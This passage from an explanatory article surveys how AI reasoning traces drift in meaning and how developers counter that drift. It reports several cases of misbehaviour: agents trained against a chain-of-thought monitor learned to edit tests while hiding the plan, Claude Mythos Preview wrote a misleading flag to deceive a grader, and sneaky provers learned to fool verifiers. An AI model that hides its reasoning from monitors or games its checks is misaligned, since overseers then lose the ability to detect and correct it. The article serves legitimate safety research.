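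The argument is most convincing for concepts that had no human name, like AlphaZero's. People already have the concept behind o3's "watchers", someone who oversees or grades a model, so a plain translation is enough and an extra technical term would give readers more to learn. A special label might still help while the meaning is uncertain, by discouraging readers from assuming the dictionary sense.

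### Reading the model's internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic for turning them into readable text. It uses two networks that begin as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error

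𝔼‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This is a signalling game like Lewis's, and the error term doesn't require the description to be in English. In early experiments, some pairs drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Anthropic therefore first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and added a penalty to limit the verbaliser's drift, but the quality of the writing still declined during training. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

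The descriptions can reveal reasoning that is missing from the trace. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a program despite instructions not to, and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Its written output didn't explain this, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. In another experiment, the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of how Claude Opus 4.6 represented even numbers. They then adjusted the model's activations using the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions, and the model chose odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced its choices.

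To find out what "watchers" means, a researcher could read the descriptions at that word in many traces and check whether they refer to characters in the story or to whoever grades the model. But a verbaliser copied from the drifted model might use "watchers" in the same new sense. Copying the verbaliser from an earlier checkpoint should reduce this risk. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their verbalisers seem to work on other versions of the same model, although they did not study this carefully.

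The descriptions also contain many errors. One verbaliser wrongly described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to a particular chronicle. The general theme of a description is usually more reliable than its details, and a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens is more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the passage against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's thinking this way. A verbaliser may also be unable to put some information into words.

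The length of the descriptions also limits this method. Each is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 1,000-token trace would produce about 500,000 tokens of text. Anthropic considers it impractical to describe more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. A developer therefore has to choose which words to examine. Word counts and context comparisons can suggest candidates, but they will miss a familiar word if its new sense changes neither how often it appears nor the words around it.

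## How can drift be discouraged, and what does that cost?

Developers can discourage drift by rewarding ordinary wording, training a model on readable examples, or limiting how far it moves from its starting point. The effect on performance has ranged from none to a clear loss of accuracy. Most of these methods check only whether text looks like human language, so they can miss a familiar word used with a new meaning. Penalising a model for bad thoughts carries a different risk, which is that the model can learn to leave them out of its written reasoning.

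### Early remedies for communicating agents

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) studies drift with a translation game. One agent translates a French image caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both first learn from human translations, then train together. During joint training, the first agent earns more reward when the second assigns a higher probability to the correct German caption. This reward does not require the English message to be good English.

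With no other constraint, the German improved while the English deteriorated. One model began to use "punk" for a child in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English version had "child", although no training text had linked the two words. The second agent had adapted and could translate "punk" as "Kind", German for "child". This is a clearer case of semantic drift than most examples from reasoning traces, because the researchers knew what each message was supposed to mean.

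Lee and colleagues then added two terms to the reward. One came from a language model that scored how probable the message was as English. Fluency alone doesn't protect meaning, since an agent that needs to communicate "2 elephants and 1 lion" could send "democracy is a political system". The other term came from a model that scored how well the message matched the picture. With both, the first agent's reward is

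log p<sub>B</sub>(German | English) + β<sub>LM</sub> log p<sub>LM</sub>(English) + β<sub>G</sub> log p<sub>G</sub>(picture | English),

where p<sub>B</sub> is the second agent's probability and the two β values set the weight of each addition.

| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| First agent frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Reward for German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
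| With the fluency term | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With the fluency and picture terms | 23.7 | 27.9 |

These are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, and higher is better. Both additions improved the German as well as the English, so keeping the language natural did not reduce performance in this game. The researchers also found no cases like "punk" when they used the picture term. But that term works only when there is a picture to compare with the message, which a reasoning trace about a proof or a program does not have.

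Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, left the reward alone and changed the training procedure. They borrowed the idea from research on how human languages become more regular as each generation learns them from a limited number of examples. Each round has four steps:

1. The program copies the current agent, called the student, to make a teacher.
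2. The teacher trains for reward with a partner for a short time, and may drift a little.
3. The teacher performs the task many times, and the program records its messages.
4. The student learns to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps, then starts the next round.

The limit in the last step should help the student pick up the teacher's regular habits without memorising its quirks. In most rounds, the student's English was more natural than its teacher's. In the same translation game, ordinary reward training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English score. When the researchers stopped the procedure partway and continued with reward alone, the English immediately began to deteriorate, so the method had restrained drift without removing the incentive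 for it.

Another approach mixes reward training with continued training on human text. Giving the human text more weight protected the English, but at the highest weight the German was 3.6 points worse than with seeded iterated learning. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, later found that the mixed approach could collapse late in training and that seeded iterated learning made agents worse at predicting human text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

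### How DeepSeek made R1's reasoning more readable

The best-documented remedies for a large reasoning model come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) first describes R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Training rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between designated tags. Its score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues think the mixing came from the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages.

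DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in four stages:

1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those with right answers and a readable format. People rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model used these as a guide to rewrite more, and people checked the results. A fresh copy of the base model then learned from them.
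2. That model went through reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. The resulting model wrote new traces. DeepSeek discarded those with wrong answers, mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and kept about 600,000. The base model learned from these and about 200,000 other examples.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning used the language reward again.

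This alternation resembles seeded iterated learning, although DeepSeek also edited and filtered the examples.

The language reward is simply

(words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought).

DeepSeek scored each reasoning trace by the share of its words in the target language, so a 200-word English trace that included 20 Chinese words would score 0.9. It added this score to the reward for correctness, which is 1 or 0 on mathematics problems. If we ignore the reward for formatting, a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 1, so the model can't gain by giving up a right answer for purer English.

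The language reward can still have a strong effect. DeepSeek's training method subtracts the average reward for a problem from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose four attempts are all correct, two entirely in English and two 90% in English. The rewards are 2, 2, 1.9 and 1.9, and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the training multipliers are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two right and two wrong answers, all entirely in English, would produce the same multipliers. Once a model reliably solves a problem, using a little Chinese can therefore lower an attempt's multiplier as much as a wrong answer did before.

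Guo and colleagues tested the language reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept language consistency in the model's reasoning stable, whereas consistency declined steadily without it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores fell slightly.

The results for the full-size model are harder to interpret:

| Stage | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
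|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| R1 after readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| After filtered traces | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| Released R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The mathematics scores in the second row are low mostly because the model had learned from only a few thousand examples at that stage and had not yet had its own reinforcement learning, rather than because its reasoning was made readable. The released R1 did better than R1-Zero on AIME and programming but worse on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics competition, and on graduate-level science. Making the reasoning readable may have lowered those scores, but the two models also differed in their data and training, so we can't tell from the table by how much.

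The language reward also can't detect when words change meaning. Even o3's "vantage illusions parted" would score a perfect 1 for English. The rewritten examples taught R1 to reason in a natural first-person style, which Guo and colleagues warn may lead users to trust it more than they should. They say the style mainly reflects DeepSeek's own design choices.

### Limits on distance and length

DeepSeek also penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. For an output o, the penalty is

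β (r − ln r − 1), with r = π<sub>ref</sub>(o) / π(o),

where π is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference copy, and β was 0.001. If an output becomes ten times as probable as it was in the reference, the penalty is about 0.0014, which is tiny next to training multipliers of around 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400 steps for R1-Zero. Each replacement reset the penalty to zero, so it could slow drift but set no limit on the total distance.

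A stronger penalty for drifting from a fixed reference should preserve language better, but it penalizes strange wording and unusually good reasoning alike. In Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, a penalty of this kind made the speaker easier for people to understand but slightly less successful with its trained partner. Sullivan and Koller proved that a cap on drift also caps reward, but their theorem doesn't establish how much reward must be lost.

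Length limits can discourage drift or encourage it. The agents in the translation game tended to repeat words until their messages became very long, so Lee and colleagues removed this padding by capping each English message at the length of the French caption. Lu and colleagues found that such a cap slowed drift but didn't stop it, reducing the loss of English from 10.2 points to 6.0.

A length penalty can remove useless repetition from a model's reasoning, but it also rewards the model for leaving out words that a reader needs. Suppose each token lowers the reward by 0.0001. Cutting a trace from 3,000 tokens to 1,000 then raises the reward by 0.2, whether the missing text was a loop of "overshadow" or an explanation of why the model changed a test. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (OpenAI, 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warn that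 such penalties could make models do more of their reasoning internally, though OpenAI had not found shorter reasoning to be a problem at that time.

### What happens when training penalises bad thoughts

Developers may want to penalise a model when a monitor sees a plan to cheat in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues tried this on coding tasks where the agent had to make a program pass its tests. The agent could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. To detect this, the researchers undid any changes to the tests and ran them again.

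An agent rewarded only for passing tests cheated more and more, and the cheating was plain in its chain of thought. A second agent earned reward only if it passed the tests and a monitor found no sign of cheating in its reasoning. This agent cheated less and wrote more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and by the end of training the monitor caught almost none of it.

A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 30% of the time, while cheating always passes:

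| What the agent does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 |

With the penalty, honesty earns more reward than open cheating, but hidden cheating earns even more. In the experiment, training against the monitor helped at first, but hidden cheating increased quickly about a quarter of the way through. Developers would find it hard to stop training in time, because in most real tasks they have no independent way to count the cheating that the monitor misses.

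The agent hid its plans without a new vocabulary. In one published trace, it discussed sensible ways to fix the program in ordinary English, then changed a test so it would pass. The trace would probably have scored high on readability. Google's later experiment fits the same pattern, since signs of cheating rose while words about it became rarer. Baker and colleagues say that a model might learn a language the monitor can't read if training continued long enough, but they did not observe this.

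The study is limited because its agent was not a frontier model, its monitor saw only the reasoning, and the cheating was simple enough to need little written planning. Complex cheating may be harder to hide. Still, Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if the model is then slightly less capable or needs more computing power to run.

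They also tried using the monitor only after training, to reject suspicious attempts and ask for new ones, up to 32 times. This doesn't teach the agent to hide anything, but halfway through its training, the openly cheating agent often failed to produce a single attempt that the monitor accepted.

Rewarding a model for reasoning in one language, such as English, seems less dangerous than penalizing bad thoughts, because leaving out a plan to cheat doesn't change the share of English words. Using a second model to grade whether the reasoning is "clear and sensible" could be riskier, since the grader might give a lower score to an honest account of cheating.

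### Known cases of pressure on reasoning text

Developers have put training pressure on the reasoning of some released models, by design or by accident. When training R1 on general questions, DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, partly to avoid interfering with the reasoning. It scored harmlessness on the reasoning as well, which created an incentive to avoid harmful-looking reasoning.

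Safety training appears to have made OpenAI's o3 repeat odd words more often, since they were much rarer before that stage. According to Schoen, the safety training included supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning text itself. If this fine-tuning was the cause, training meant to improve the model's behaviour also made its reasoning harder to read. But comparing the model before and after safety training can't show which part of the training was responsible.

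At Anthropic, the pressure came from a technical error. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the code that calculates rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks were office work, use of a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that an earlier error had already exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding that earlier error.

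Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Among runs with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview, though the rise might have come from greater capability rather than the error. On mathematics problems, the model did just as well when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggests that it wasn't relying on a private code there.

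The effects of training pressure can also pass from one model to the next. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer can therefore stop scoring the reasoning and still produce a model with habits that came from scoring it. This complicates the dispute over why Claude's traces have been so readable.

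Anthropic says it doesn't train models directly against its monitors, so that the monitors stay useful. When a monitor reveals a problem, researchers look for the cause and build a separate test and separate training data. This reduces the pressure on models to evade the monitors but may not remove it. Baker and colleagues point out that if developers fix only the flaws a monitor detects, cheating it can't detect may continue to earn reward.

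### Training a model to write for a checker

Prover-verifier training rewards a model for solutions that a weaker model can check. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, a small verifier learns to judge whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that fool it. The verifier then trains on new solutions from both, and the process repeats. The sneaky prover's solutions push the verifier to look for real errors. Without them, the helpful prover might learn to be persuasive instead of clear.

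As training went on, people also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's. The same process can therefore produce a model that makes wrong answers convincing. The helpful prover also lost accuracy (the "legibility tax"), which the later decoupled version avoided by having a second model do the rewriting.

Both versions concern solutions to mathematics problems. If a developer applied the method to hidden reasoning, training would again push that reasoning toward whatever satisfies a grader. Baker and colleagues suggest studying rewards for legibility and scoring only part of the chain of thought, but they didn't test whether a model would still learn to hide its plans.

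### What users can do

Users can't change a model's training, but they can ask for plainer reports. *Pairing with AI #2* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes instructions for Claude Code based on Simplified Technical English. The aerospace industry developed this restricted form of English in the 1980s so that mechanics who weren't native speakers could follow maintenance manuals. The full standard has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words. The developer used only some of it, because the whole manual would have been too long and probably too restrictive.

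The developer wrote the instructions after struggling to understand Claude Opus 5. In one code review, the model called an acknowledgement message "garnish" and warned that garnish "shouldn't be able to take the meal down". It apparently meant that a permissions error might block the acknowledgement and summary, but shouldn't block the review itself. After using the instructions for a few days, the developer reported shorter sentences, no odd analogies and no invented jargon.

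One of the rules is to put the main clause first. "The behavior I deleted the comment about still holds" becomes "The behavior still holds", followed by a separate sentence about the comment. This is clearer, but both versions also say that "the spec keeps it honest", which presumably means an automated test checks the behavior. A user may still need to ask what such a phrase means.

The blog post describes one person's experience and concerns only the text that users see. There is little reason to expect the same instructions to change how the model reasons. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models have trouble following instructions about their reasoning text. That may be changing, since GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in most traces in OpenAI's later tests. If a style instruction did change the reasoning, that would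 also raise a concern, because a model that can rewrite its reasoning for a user may also be able to leave things out.

### Comparing the options

The last column of the table describes how each method could make a reader more confident than the evidence justifies.

| Method | Effect | Cost | Risk of false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for using one language | Prevented growing language mixing in a 7-billion-parameter model | Slightly lower coding scores | High for changed meanings, because odd English gets full marks |
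| Fine-tuning on readable traces | Gives the next round of training a readable starting point | Work to write and check examples; effect on accuracy unclear | Moderate, because a natural style can invite too much trust |
| Penalty for moving from the starting model | Slows drift, or limits it if the penalty is strong and the reference fixed | May discourage better reasoning too | Moderate, because a few words can change meaning at little cost |
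| Filtering traces before reuse | Removes mixed languages and obvious gibberish | Loses some correct solutions | Moderate, because a filter passes any oddity it can't detect |
| Penalising bad thoughts | Reduces cheating at first, then hides it | The monitor stops being useful | Very high |
| Prover-verifier training | Makes solutions easier to check | Lower accuracy, unless a second model does the rewriting | Moderate, or high if readers mistake a rewritten solution for the original reasoning |
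| Plain-language instructions | Make reports easier to read | Can make reports longer | High if users assume that the reasoning is equally clear |
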